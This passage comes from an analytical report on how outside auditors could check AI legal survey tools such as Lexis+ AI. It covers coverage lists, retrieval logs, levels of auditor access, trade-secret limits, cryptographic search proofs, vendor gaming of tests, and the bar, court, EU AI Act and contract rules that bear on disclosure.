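### Search notices and version numbers

A search notice appears with each answer and describes the search the software ran for that question. It might read, "Searched statutes in 48 states. Ohio and Utah did not load. Regulations not searched." It could also warn that the software searched only the unemployment chapters. That would reveal part of *r*, because this restriction removes provisions before the software ranks anything.

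The notice explains few errors, but it may be the most useful disclosure for a practicing lawyer. A lawyer who reads it knows to search Ohio and Utah law by hand, while the survey alone would have shown blanks for those two states.

Version numbers and change notes show which measurements were taken on the same version of a tool, though they don't measure any of the four probabilities. If Lexis+ AI's recall rose and the notes listed a new language model but the same index and search software, the improvement would have to come from *g* or *u*.

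A survey tool needs separate version numbers for the index, the search software, and the model with its instructions, because a system's behavior can change while its model stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their list of causes includes hidden instructions, filters and databases that the company updates periodically.

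### A retrieval log

A retrieval log records the searches the software ran for one question and the passages it gave the model. Combined with an answer key, logs measure more than any of the cheaper items. Suppose LexisNexis released them for all 692 or so questions whose recorded answer is "yes", and they showed the following invented counts:

| | Questions | Tool answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Provision reached the model | 250 | 190 |
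| Provision did not reach the model | 442 | 11 |
| Total | 692 | 201 |

Recall is 201 ÷ 692, or 0.29, as in the Stanford test. The provision reached the model 36% of the time, so *cr* is 0.36. The other two probabilities are *g* = 190 ÷ 250 = 0.76 and *u* = 11 ÷ 442 ≈ 0.02.

The coverage list would separate *c* from *r*, which the logs do not. If it showed that 623 of the 692 provisions were in the corpus, *c* would be 0.90 and *r* would be 250 ÷ 623, or 0.40. LexisNexis would then have reason to spend on search first, because a perfect search would raise recall to about 0.69, while completing the corpus would raise it only to about 0.32.

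The logs measure *g* only for provisions that the search found, which may be the most clearly worded. If the model misreads oddly worded provisions more often, a better search would help less than this calculation predicts.

### The vendor's own test results

Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy for its research chatbot without publishing the questions or the grading standard. A useful disclosure would include both, along with the answer key, the version tested and a count of each kind of error. Since the vendor can read its logs, it could also publish all four probabilities. These would apply to the vendor's own mix of questions, which may be easier than a customer's.

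Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Existing studies of legal AI measure only the first. For a survey tool, this is a reason to report omissions separately from false positives, because a lawyer is much less likely to catch an omission.

A vendor can test its tool on questions it answers well, so its scores need checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, which can reveal whether it published only the favorable results.

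### A test connection

A test connection lets an auditor change one part of the tool and leave the rest alone. The auditor can measure *g* for every law in the answer key, including those the search missed, by giving the model each provision directly, and can measure *u* by withholding the provision. If the auditor loads a fixed set of codes they have already checked, *c* equals 1, so the share of provisions that reach the model is *r*.

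The auditor could also add invented statutes to the test corpus, such as an Alaska law that lets the state deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. No model could have learned this law in training. If the tool answers that Alaska allows the deduction when the law is in the corpus, and that it doesn't after the auditor removes the law, the first answer came from the text.

Giving the auditor access to a test copy takes the vendor more work than any other disclosure, because the vendor has to build the connection, secure it and help the auditor use it. The results also come from the test copy, so the auditor still needs the coverage list to know what the live product searches, and some evidence that the two versions work the same way.

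### The smallest set that would explain the Alabama error

The table shows how far each disclosure would narrow down why Lexis+ AI missed section 25-11-14, Alabama's food-stamp rule.

| Disclosure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage list by title | Whether title 25 is in the corpus, and its date | Whether chapter 11 is there |
| Coverage list by section | Whether the current section is in the corpus | Failed search or misreading |
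| Search notice | Whether Alabama failed to load, or the software searched only the unemployment chapter | Poor ranking or misreading |
| Version numbers | Whether today's tool is the one that made the error | The cause |
| Retrieval log | Whether the section reached the model, and what the model answered | If it did not, whether the corpus contained it |
| Vendor's test results | How common each kind of failure is | The cause in Alabama |
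| Test connection | Whether the model can read the section correctly | Why the live search missed it |

A section-level coverage list and a retrieval log for the same version of the tool are the smallest set of disclosures that will always explain an error. Sometimes one is enough, because the search could not have found a section that the list shows was missing, and a log showing that the model received the section and answered "no" also shows that the section was covered.

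A vendor that considers full logs too revealing could instead report what happened to one named section. There are five possible answers:

- The section was not in the index in its current form.
- A filter removed it.
- It ranked too low, or the software cut it for length.
- The model received it and answered "no".
- The model answered "yes", but the software dropped the state from the final list.

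Any of these replies would show where the Alabama error arose without revealing how the search ranks passages or which sections ranked higher. The method works only for a law that the auditor can already name, and the auditor has to trust the reply. It could explain the original error only if LexisNexis kept its logs.

### A sample coverage entry and retrieval log

The documents can be short. In the samples below, only the citation and the subjects of the two chapters are real.

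**Coverage entry**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Code of Alabama, title 25 |
| Kind of text | Statutory text without annotations |
| Current through | Laws in force on July 1, 2026 |
| Loaded into survey index | July 9, 2026 |
| Index version | AL-2026-07-09 |
| Chapter 4, unemployment compensation | 140 of 140 sections |
| Chapter 11, directory of new hires | 15 of 15 sections |
| Expired rules | Kept, with an end date where the text gives one |
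| Regulations | Separate entry, current through June 15, 2026 |
| Court decisions | Not searched |
| Known problems | Two amendments to chapter 4 not yet entered |

**Retrieval log**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | September 14, 2026, 10:42 a.m. |
| Versions | Index AL-2026-07-09; search 6.2; model and instructions 3.1 |
| Question | Does state law authorize deducting SNAP overpayments from unemployment benefits? |
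| Searches run | "SNAP overissuance deduction"; "unemployment benefits offset" |
| Alabama sections left after filtering | 310 |
| Passages given to the model | 8, including the child-support deduction in chapter 4 |
| Section 25-11-14 | In index; passed filter; ranked 14th; not given to the model |
| Model's answer for Alabama | No authority found |
| Shown to user | Alabama omitted |

In this example the corpus is complete, but the search failed because the software kept only eight passages and the right one ranked fourteenth. It may have ranked low because neither search used the statute's own term, "food stamp". The log does not show whether the model would have read the section correctly. To test that, the auditor would still have to paste the section into a question.

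The index version appears in both documents, which lets an auditor confirm that the coverage entry describes the text the tool searched that morning.

### Documenting a corpus that changes every week

AI developers already have standard formats for much of this information. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, origin, processing and maintainers. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Developers usually write these documents once per release, but a legal corpus changes whenever a legislature or agency acts.

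A vendor could divide the documentation by how often the facts change. The datasheet would cover what rarely changes, such as how the software splits statutes into passages and what it does with expired rules. The software would generate the coverage table directly from the index, because weekly tables for fifty states come to 2,600 state entries a year, far too many for staff to write by hand.

The model card would list test scores for a specific version and the conditions under which they expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For a survey tool, a score on unemployment law could remain valid until the vendor changes the model, its instructions, the search software or the part of the index that covers the tested chapters. A new Ohio tax statute would not affect the score, but a corrected copy of Alabama's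 chapter 11 would require repeating the food-stamp question.

### How much access an auditor needs

Much of the research on auditors' access concerns the AI models themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The last column below shows them adapted to a survey tool.

| Access | What the auditor of an AI model gets | Equivalent for a survey tool |
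|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's queries | An ordinary account |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | A retrieval log |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any test without copying the model | A test connection |
| White-box | The full model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Copies of the index, search software and model |
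| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, data and internal test results | A coverage list, change notes and the vendor's tests |

Outside-the-box access requires no access to the model. Casper and colleagues say it can help auditors design better tests, spot likely problems, and trace a known problem to its source. They cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

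For a survey tool, auditors can learn things from documentation that they cannot learn from the model. A language model's weights would not show whether chapter 11 of Alabama's title 25 is in the corpus, and a vendor that uses another company's model may not have the weights to share. Casper and colleagues base much of their case for white-box access on attacks that make a model misbehave, which have little to do with missing statutes. But their objection that black-box testing prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately applies fully to survey tools.

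They also criticize Google for telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google was partly right about survey tools. An auditor with a coverage list and logs may have little need for the code, but inputs and outputs alone would not explain the Alabama error.

Auditors would need to query the tool even if the vendor documented it, because a list of the laws it covers might be accurate while the tool still misses most of them in searches. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence about the specific system.

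Later proposals differ on where one level of access ends and the next begins. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) keeps the four levels of model access from Casper and colleagues and describes ways to provide them, including isolated test environments and encrypted connections. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has three levels. It counts fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own data) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it at the de facto white-box level or above. Because "grey-box access" can mean different things, an audit report should list what the auditors could see and change.

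The 2026 proposal also warns that query limits can prevent statistically significant results. LexisNexis's terms ban automated queries, which creates the same problem for anyone who wants to repeat thousands of state questions.

Brundage and colleagues define their four levels by how much confidence an audit provides. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system and rely heavily on the company's statements. At the second level, auditors spend months and also review internal documents, interview staff and check that the audited model is the one customers use. The two highest levels are meant to detect most concealment and eventually deliberate deception, but they are not yet feasible.

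They estimate that a safety and security audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second, but they call these figures very uncertain. An audit of one survey tool would be much narrower and should cost less, though it would need at least two features of the second level: rerunning some of the vendor's tests and confirming that the audited version is the live one.

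*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tests an audit process on two systems closer in scale to a legal product, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool. The process includes interviewing everyone involved in a system and using a chart to rate the system against best practices. An audit of this kind might find that nobody at a vendor is responsible for checking state codes for gaps. It would not measure how many provisions are missing, so it could supplement a coverage list but not replace it.

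### The trade secret argument

Afane and colleagues accept that the companies "understandably protect proprietary methods", though they add that this hinders assessment. A vendor's argument for secrecy could run as follows:

1. A survey tool's corpus and search method have commercial value because competitors do not know them.
2. Disclosure would reveal them.
3. No narrower disclosure would meet users' needs.
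4. The vendor should therefore keep its corpus and search method confidential.

The claim about commercial value is strong for the search method, because ranking rules, filters and instructions to the model take time and money to develop, and a competitor could copy them. Editors' notes, subject tags and the terms of licenses for other publishers' material are valuable too. Anyone can read the statutes themselves, so the claim is weak for them, and a competitor would learn almost nothing new from a bare list of state codes.

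Whether disclosure reveals anything valuable depends on the item. A coverage list shows which texts the tool searches but not how it ranks them. It could reveal which annotated codes a vendor has licensed, but LexisNexis has itself published a count of its official publishing contracts. The dates in the list would also show how quickly each vendor updates each state's statutes. This might embarrass a slow vendor, but it would not give away a secret, and customers are entitled to care about update speed.

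Disclosing retrieval logs is riskier. One log reveals little, but a competitor with thousands could train its own search software to imitate the rankings. Logs could also expose editors' notes if the software includes those notes in the passages it gives the model. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI model weights. Sharing a small part of the weights is probably safe, but the results of certain calculations on them could let someone reconstruct them. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

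The weakest claim is that no narrower disclosure would be enough. A status report on one named section would explain the Alabama error, and a log could list section numbers without search terms, scores or editors' notes. The vendor could also limit how many reports each customer requests. These options would be enough for most people who want to know why the tool missed a law, though not for a researcher who wants to improve the search method.

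The argument therefore supports keeping ranking rules and large collections of logs confidential, but not the list of codes and their dates.

### Checking a tool without publishing its method

A vendor can also let an auditor inspect, in confidence, what it won't publish. The auditor would examine the index and logs at the vendor's offices and release only totals. With the invented figures above, the auditor could report publicly that 69 provisions were missing from the corpus, the search failed to pass another 373 to the model, and the model misread 60, without disclosing any search terms.

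Other industries already give inspectors and reviewers controlled access to sensitive sites and data. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaking its methods than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

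Readers still have to trust the auditor, whom the vendor may be paying, and check what the audit covered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews of its safety framework, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A similar review of a survey tool might certify that staff follow an update schedule without checking whether any statute is missing.

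A sealed test environment requires less trust in the auditor. It runs the auditor's questions on a copy of the tool and releases only agreed results, so the vendor cannot see the questions and the auditor cannot copy the index. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

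Auditors could prepare their tests on a mock version of the tool, as Casper and colleagues describe for AI models. A legal vendor might provide a small index of invented statutes, and the auditor would write and debug the test on it. The vendor would then run the finished test on the real index.

### Cryptographic proof of a search

A vendor can use cryptography to prove that it ran the search it promised, without letting anyone inspect the index. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole index. If the vendor changes the index later, the fingerprint no longer matches. After a search, the vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the results came from the stated method and the committed index but reveals nothing else about the index.

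In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces a proof only when a customer disputes a result, and they name legal search as a possible use. They tested it on standard collections, including one million image descriptions stored as lists of numbers like those used in search by meaning. On a server with 256 processor cores, producing a proof took about 6 seconds with a search setting that needed less computation and 29 seconds with a more accurate one. Checking a proof took milliseconds. The more accurate setting ranked the closest match first only half the time, but placed it among the top 100 results 96% of the time. An ordinary version of the same search method did about as well, so the limitation came from the method, not the proof.

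*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) made proofs practical for a more accurate method that many large search systems use. A proof took 0.8 seconds for one million entries and 2.0 seconds for 100 million, and the search ranked the closest match first more than 90% of the time. In a complete RAG system that answered general questions, the most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per query. If a fifty-state survey ran one such search per state, producing the proofs one after another would take about 11 minutes, so a vendor would probably produce them only for disputed answers.

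These proofs would not have explained the Alabama error. If LexisNexis had committed to an index without chapter 11, it could have produced a valid proof that its search found nothing there. Avramov and colleagues treat the quality of the index as a separate question, and Qiu and colleagues leave it to others to establish which version is current. Neither system can force a vendor to produce a proof. A valid proof shows that the vendor followed its search method, but not that the method is good.

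The proofs add protection against a false log. An auditor could also use them for a stronger known-item test by searching for the exact text of section 25-11-14. If the index contains the section, it should appear at or near the top of the results. If a proven search doesn't return it, the section is much more likely to be missing from the corpus, though the search could also miss it because it is approximate or because the software split the text differently.

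Both systems cover only searches that compare meanings. A legal tool may also use keywords, filters and a second round of ranking, and each would need its own proof, as would the language model's answer. Avramov and colleagues note that researchers are developing proofs for language models too, which could be combined with theirs.

### Gaming and leaked test questions

Casper and colleagues warn that developers can change a model's answers to known test questions without fixing the underlying flaws. A survey vendor could raise its score this way by adding "food stamp" as a synonym for SNAP, which would fix the published example but leave similar problems with other terms.

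Publishing the vendor's own test questions lets outsiders judge whether the questions are realistic, but it also lets the vendor and its competitors tune their tools to them. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after retiring it and let an auditor see the current one in confidence.

Outside auditors also reveal their questions to the vendor, because every question they enter through an ordinary account goes to the vendor's servers. They can easily write new questions about invented statutes, since they write the law and already know the answer, but these questions work only with a test connection or a sealed environment.

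A vendor could also give auditors a better version of the tool than customers get. To check, the auditor can put some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account on the same day. If the two accounts' answers differ from each other much more often than the ordinary account's answers differ when a question is repeated, the audit results may not apply to the version customers use.

If buyers compare vendors by the number of sections covered, a vendor can also inflate its coverage list by adding repealed sections, which makes current law harder to find. Counting only sections in force removes that incentive, and a random sample from the official codes exposes vendors that list sections their index lacks.

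## Whether professional rules, courts, buyers or regulators can require disclosure

Vendors could publish coverage lists, but they have little reason to unless someone with power over them insists. Bar associations and courts have power over the lawyers who use survey tools, while the laws and contracts that bind vendors mostly deal with other matters, such as privacy and training data.

### What lawyers must know about their tools

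The American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most states have adopted in some form, issued its advice on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in 2024. As Williams summarizes it, lawyers should reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They may draw on other people's expertise, and may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

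A lawyer who uses Lexis+ AI for a survey would struggle to meet this standard, because only LexisNexis knows what law the tool doesn't search, and that omission is one of its most important limitations. The opinion requires the lawyer to understand the tool but doesn't give them a right to that information.

New York's courts use the same phrase in a rule that took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created the rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, which lets lawyers and parties use AI to prepare court papers without telling the court. Part 161 also contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt, and users are expected to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations only under this optional text. The new duty to review AI-assisted papers is also in the model rule, although the announcement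 by the New York State Unified Court System (2026) can give the impression that it applies everywhere.

Under the model rule, anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have reviewed it and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious" material. That wording doesn't suit surveys well. Suppose a lawyer relied on Lexis+ AI's list and wrote in a brief that only Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. If the brief cited real statutes, it would contain nothing fabricated, yet it would omit 25 of the 28 states on the Labor Department's 2021 list. Older rules against false statements might still apply to the lawyer, but they would not apply to LexisNexis.

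These duties bind users because a court's power to punish depends on who appears before it and who signs the papers, and a company that sells research software does neither. Bar authorities can discipline only the lawyers they license. Librarians' advice to the public also focuses on users. The American Association of Law Libraries' *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research* (2026) teaches people without legal training to write better prompts and check answers against trusted sources.

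### What New York asks for and what it gets

Lawyers' duties could still pressure vendors. If lawyers had to know a tool's error rate before using it, they might refuse to buy tools whose error rates are unknown. Williams, who works for New York's Appellate Division, looked for this kind of evidence in the state's rules, ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials on AI.

There is demand for information about these tools' error rates. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a bar report advises legal aid organizations to measure error rates themselves. But the state bar has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams argues that New York's legal institutions have relied on procedure instead: written policies, checklists, training and human review.

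A law firm's verification policy can fail to keep AI errors out of court filings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and the task required.

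The New York courts have the same problem as buyers. Their technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task. At least one New York judge has improvised reliability tests of an AI tool while deciding a case.

Williams concludes that no body of evidence exists for generative legal tools outside document review, which is a slight overstatement. The paper does not discuss the 2026 Stanford test, which measured error rates for two named tools, though only in one field of law and for undated versions.

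Williams lists five choices for lawyers when checking a tool's output takes a lot of work: turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that are easy to check, redo all the work, or check some of it and accept the remaining risk. Because checking every "no" in a survey means redoing all the work, many lawyers will probably accept the risk. As long as they do, their duty to understand a tool places no burden on its vendor.

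### Electronic discovery as a precedent

Courts have accepted one kind of legal software, technology-assisted review, because of its measured results. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses those examples to classify the rest. Williams notes that courts have allowed this for more than a decade and calls it the only area of legal technology with enough evidence behind it.

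In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal court in New York gave an early approval to computer-assisted document review. The defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, including those it had marked irrelevant, unless they were privileged. It also agreed to check a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. Judge Andrew Peck wrote that this openness made the method easier to approve.

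In the final check, lawyers read random samples of the documents the software selected and the documents it rejected. Suppose a company collects 500,000 documents, and the software selects 60,000 as relevant and rejects 440,000. The lawyers read 1,000 of the selected documents and find that 800 are relevant, so about 48,000 of the 60,000 should be. They then read 2,000 of the rejected documents and find that 20, or 1%, are relevant, which implies that the software missed about 4,400.

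estimated recall = 48,000 ÷ (48,000 + 4,400) ≈ 0.92

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 missed documents. A 95% confidence interval for the rejected documents gives a recall between about 0.88 and 0.95. The other side can judge whether that recall is good enough without knowing how the software ranks documents.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much more they must reveal. In 2013, a federal judge in Indiana refused to make the medical device company Biomet identify the documents it had used to train its software, although he criticized the company for not cooperating. Two years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Judge Peck noted that courts were split on the question and that sampling the results could show whether the training had worked. Vendors of survey tools can cite these cases to defend keeping their search methods secret, provided that someone measures the results.

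How well the precedent fits depends on the conditions that made measurement possible. The first three conditions in the table come from Williams, and the other two follow from how lawsuits work.

| Condition | Document review | Fifty-state survey |
|---|---|---|
| The material is a fixed set | Yes, once the company has collected it | Mostly: the codes are finite and public, but legislatures keep changing them |
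| People can find the right answers at reasonable cost | Yes, by reading one document at a time | For a "yes", usually; for a "no", someone has to search a whole code |
| An error rate is a suitable standard | Yes, because the law requires a reasonable search and not a perfect one | For choosing a tool, yes; for a client in an omitted state, no |
| The tester knows what the software searched | Yes | No |
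| Somebody can object and get a ruling | Yes, the other side | No |

Williams argues that generative AI does not meet the first three conditions, partly because each document it writes is unique. That is a good objection when the document is a legal brief, but a fifty-state survey is much closer to document review because it gives the same kind of answer for each state, and a lawyer can sample those answers.

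For example, Lexis+ AI's food-stamp survey left out 47 states, 25 of which had the law if the Labor Department's 2021 list is right. A lawyer who picked five of the 47 at random and researched them properly would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing law, which would have been enough to show that the survey was unreliable. A small sample is much worse at confirming that a survey is nearly complete. If only two of the 47 had the law, checking five would have found either of them only about 20% of the time.

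Sampling a survey does not show why the tool missed a law. In document review, the sample comes from the documents the software searched, so a relevant document among those it rejected is the software's error. A statute missing from a survey may never have been in the sources the tool searched.

Document review has a similar problem. If a company never collects one manager's emails, sampling the collected documents will not reveal the gap. Lawyers deal with this by arguing about whose files to collect, and a judge can order the company to collect more. The equivalent for a survey tool would be a coverage list, but an ordinary subscriber can't ask a judge to order the vendor to provide one. If a client sued over a faulty survey, a court could order the vendor to hand over its records, with protection for trade secrets, but the client would already have been harmed and the vendor might no longer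 have the logs.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the documents an audit needs. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems must prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and state in the instructions how accurate the system is. One high-risk category covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research the law and apply it to a set of facts. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies including this category by citing the risk of "potential biases, errors and opacity", which also fairly describes the problems with survey tools.

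But the high-risk category leaves out most users of such tools. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on the purpose the supplier intends. A survey tool sold to law firms therefore probably wouldn't become high-risk just because a judge also used it.

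Even a survey tool made for courts might fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, an official page of examples, classifies a tool as high-risk if it analyzes the facts of a case, finds the relevant law and suggests how it applies. A tool that searches a database by keyword or area of law counts as a search engine and is not high-risk. The page also exempts a public case-law database with natural-language search and AI summaries, on the ground that it performs only narrow procedural tasks.

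A fifty-state survey starts from a general question rather than the facts of a case, so a vendor would have a good argument that it should be classed with search engines. The argument is weaker for a tool that answers "yes" or "no" than for one that lists statutes with summaries. The argument would probably fail if the vendor built the survey into a product that drafts judgments, because the Commission's draft treats linked components as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision. Adding a human reviewer would not be enough to avoid the high-risk label.

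The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines from May 19 to June 23, 2026, and Cuatrecasas notes that they are not binding. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cooley (2026) reports that this law has been in force since July 27, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for this category. Some systems already on the market will have longer, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

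The Act also applies only to suppliers that put AI on the EU market or whose systems are used there. A survey of American state laws sold only to American lawyers would be outside it, regardless of the guidelines. Where the Act does apply, the technical documentation is for regulators and customers get the instructions, so an outside researcher might see neither.

### Training-data, purchasing and advertising rules

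California directly requires developers of certain generative AI systems to publish information about the datasets used to train them, a rule in effect since January 1, 2026, according to Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). The corpus a survey tool searches is separate from its training data, so LexisNexis could probably describe every training dataset in full without revealing whether its survey searches chapter 11 of Alabama's title 25.

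Government purchasing rules could require disclosure through vendors' contracts. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued new rules for how federal agencies buy AI, covering matters such as data ownership and dependence on a single vendor. In December 2025, it told agencies to obtain basic documentation when they buy large language models, including an acceptable use policy and a "model, system, and/or data card". A data card could easily include the date of each state's code. However, the December rules are mainly about political neutrality and do not require a list of the sources a tool searches. They apply to executive agencies, not to courts, law firms or universities.

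If the Labor Department, an executive agency, bought a survey tool to help with its yearly comparison of unemployment laws, it could require a coverage list in the contract. It could also test the tool unusually well, since it already has most of the answers.

Advertising law applies to vendors regardless of who their customers are. The US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they advertise them, and it has applied this standard to AI products. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025, it challenged the company Workado for advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text.

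A regulator could test some of the claims in survey marketing. LexisNexis's "complete 50-state survey" is fairly specific, and a tool that misses 71% of the laws in an answer key is hard to call complete. LexisNexis could reply that "complete" means the survey covers all fifty states, not that it finds every law. Other claims are too vague to have an obvious test, such as Thomson Reuters's advertising of "Fiduciary-Grade AI" for legal research.

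An advertising case might force a vendor to show its internal test results to investigators, but investigators usually keep such material confidential. The vendor could also solve its legal problem by changing the advertisement. Both companies have already softened their claims about hallucinations, and the new wording gave customers no information about coverage.

### What buyers can negotiate

A buyer can ask for contract terms that no law requires. A law firm could make renewal depend on a coverage list, notice of major changes to the index, and permission to run automated tests and publish the results. The vendor can refuse, so a large firm or a court system has more leverage than a lawyer working alone.

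Buyers seem to have concentrated on other risks. Moran (2025), in *AALL 2025 Presentation Recap*, describes a panel at which three law librarians discussed six things to consider in licenses for generative AI:

- who owns the data that users enter, and how the vendor uses it
- privacy and security
- accessibility for users with disabilities
- liability and risk
- product updates
- training and policies after the contract is signed.

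The recap does not mention which laws a tool searches or how. The closest it comes is the speakers' warning that new features may require another security review. A change to the index may likewise require another accuracy test. The Law Society of Ireland's *Evaluating AI Vendors* also focuses its advice to solicitors on client confidentiality and the use of data for training. These priorities make sense because a leak of client data can do immediate damage, while a missing statute may go unnoticed for years.

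Libraries could bargain better together. *Building the Future of Law Libraries* (2025), a report on a series of roundtables, proposes a joint organization that could negotiate with vendors and present a common position on transparency. Many participants thought an existing association could host it. Vendors would find it harder to ignore a group of libraries that refused to renew without a coverage list than separate requests from the same libraries.

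Public bodies sometimes have no better information than other customers. The Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs Canada, which serves federally appointed judges, has published an overview of AI research tools. Its entry on Lexis+ AI repeats LexisNexis's statement that answers draw on the company's "repository of Canadian legal content and use cases". A judge could not tell from that phrase whether the repository included a particular regulation.

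### Questionnaires and charters

The Canadian Association of Law Libraries has written the most useful set of questions for vendors. Its *AI in Legal Research and Writing Applications*, last updated in October 2025, asks them to state the jurisdiction and type of material in each dataset, how current it is, how often they update it, and where it has gaps. It also asks whether they give this information separately for each service within a product. This matters for surveys because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters describe their wider databases in more detail than they do their survey features.

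The guide also has questions about how the software ranks sources, what percentage of output is hallucinated, and whether old test results still represent the current system. Buyers score each topic from 0 to 5. On datasets, the public pages for the two survey tools would earn some credit for naming jurisdictions and types of law, but little for dates and none for gaps. The guide is a worksheet and does not include any vendor's answers, so each buyer has to ask the vendors again. The association could make this unnecessary by collecting and publishing the replies, along with the names of vendors that declined.

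In Britain, the Legal IT Innovators Group (Litig) published a similar questionnaire in May 2024, the *Legal IT AI Due Diligence Questionnaire*, which includes questions on how the AI works in practice and what technology it uses. Litig has some commercial weight, since its members represent about 90,000 users and £20 billion of turnover, according to Legal IT Insider's *Leading legal IT industry body launches due diligence questionnaire*.

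Litig followed this with an AI Transparency Charter in October 2025. Companies that sign it promise to support their performance claims with test data and to be honest about where users should not rely on their AI. A separate Transparency Statement, based on AI model cards, has space for details of a product's data and testing methods, which is where a vendor would put a coverage list.

The charter does not require suppliers to disclose confidential information. In Legal IT Insider's *Litig unveils AI Transparency Charter to promote responsible AI adoption*, John Craske of the law firm CMS, who founded the initiative, said suppliers could at least give their statements to prospective customers during a sale. A supplier could therefore follow the charter while keeping its statement from researchers. Craske also said Litig lacked the resources to monitor or audit compliance, though it would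 respond to reports of violations.

Few companies have joined the Litig AI Transparency Charter. In May 2026, Litig's register listed only TrialView, Harvey, unwildered and Jylo. LegalTechTalk's *Verifi joins Litig AI Transparency Charter* names a fifth company, Verifi. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis was on the register. Because so few companies have joined, their absence is less significant, and they lose little by staying out.

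In January 2026, Thomson Reuters announced its own group, the Trust in AI Alliance, with Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI, to agree on principles for responsible AI agents (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The companies named in the announcement build or host AI models. The named members do not include law librarians or law firms, who would have the most use for a list of statutes.

Bloomberg Law, a competitor, has made a promise much closer to what those customers need. *Our Approach to AI* commits the company to giving customers clear documentation of the sources its AI uses and of its benchmarking. It does not specify whether "sources" means a general description or a dated list of codes, and a customer would have to see the documents to find out. But if Bloomberg Law can provide a dated list without losing its trade secrets, the two larger companies will find it harder to explain why they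 can't do the same.
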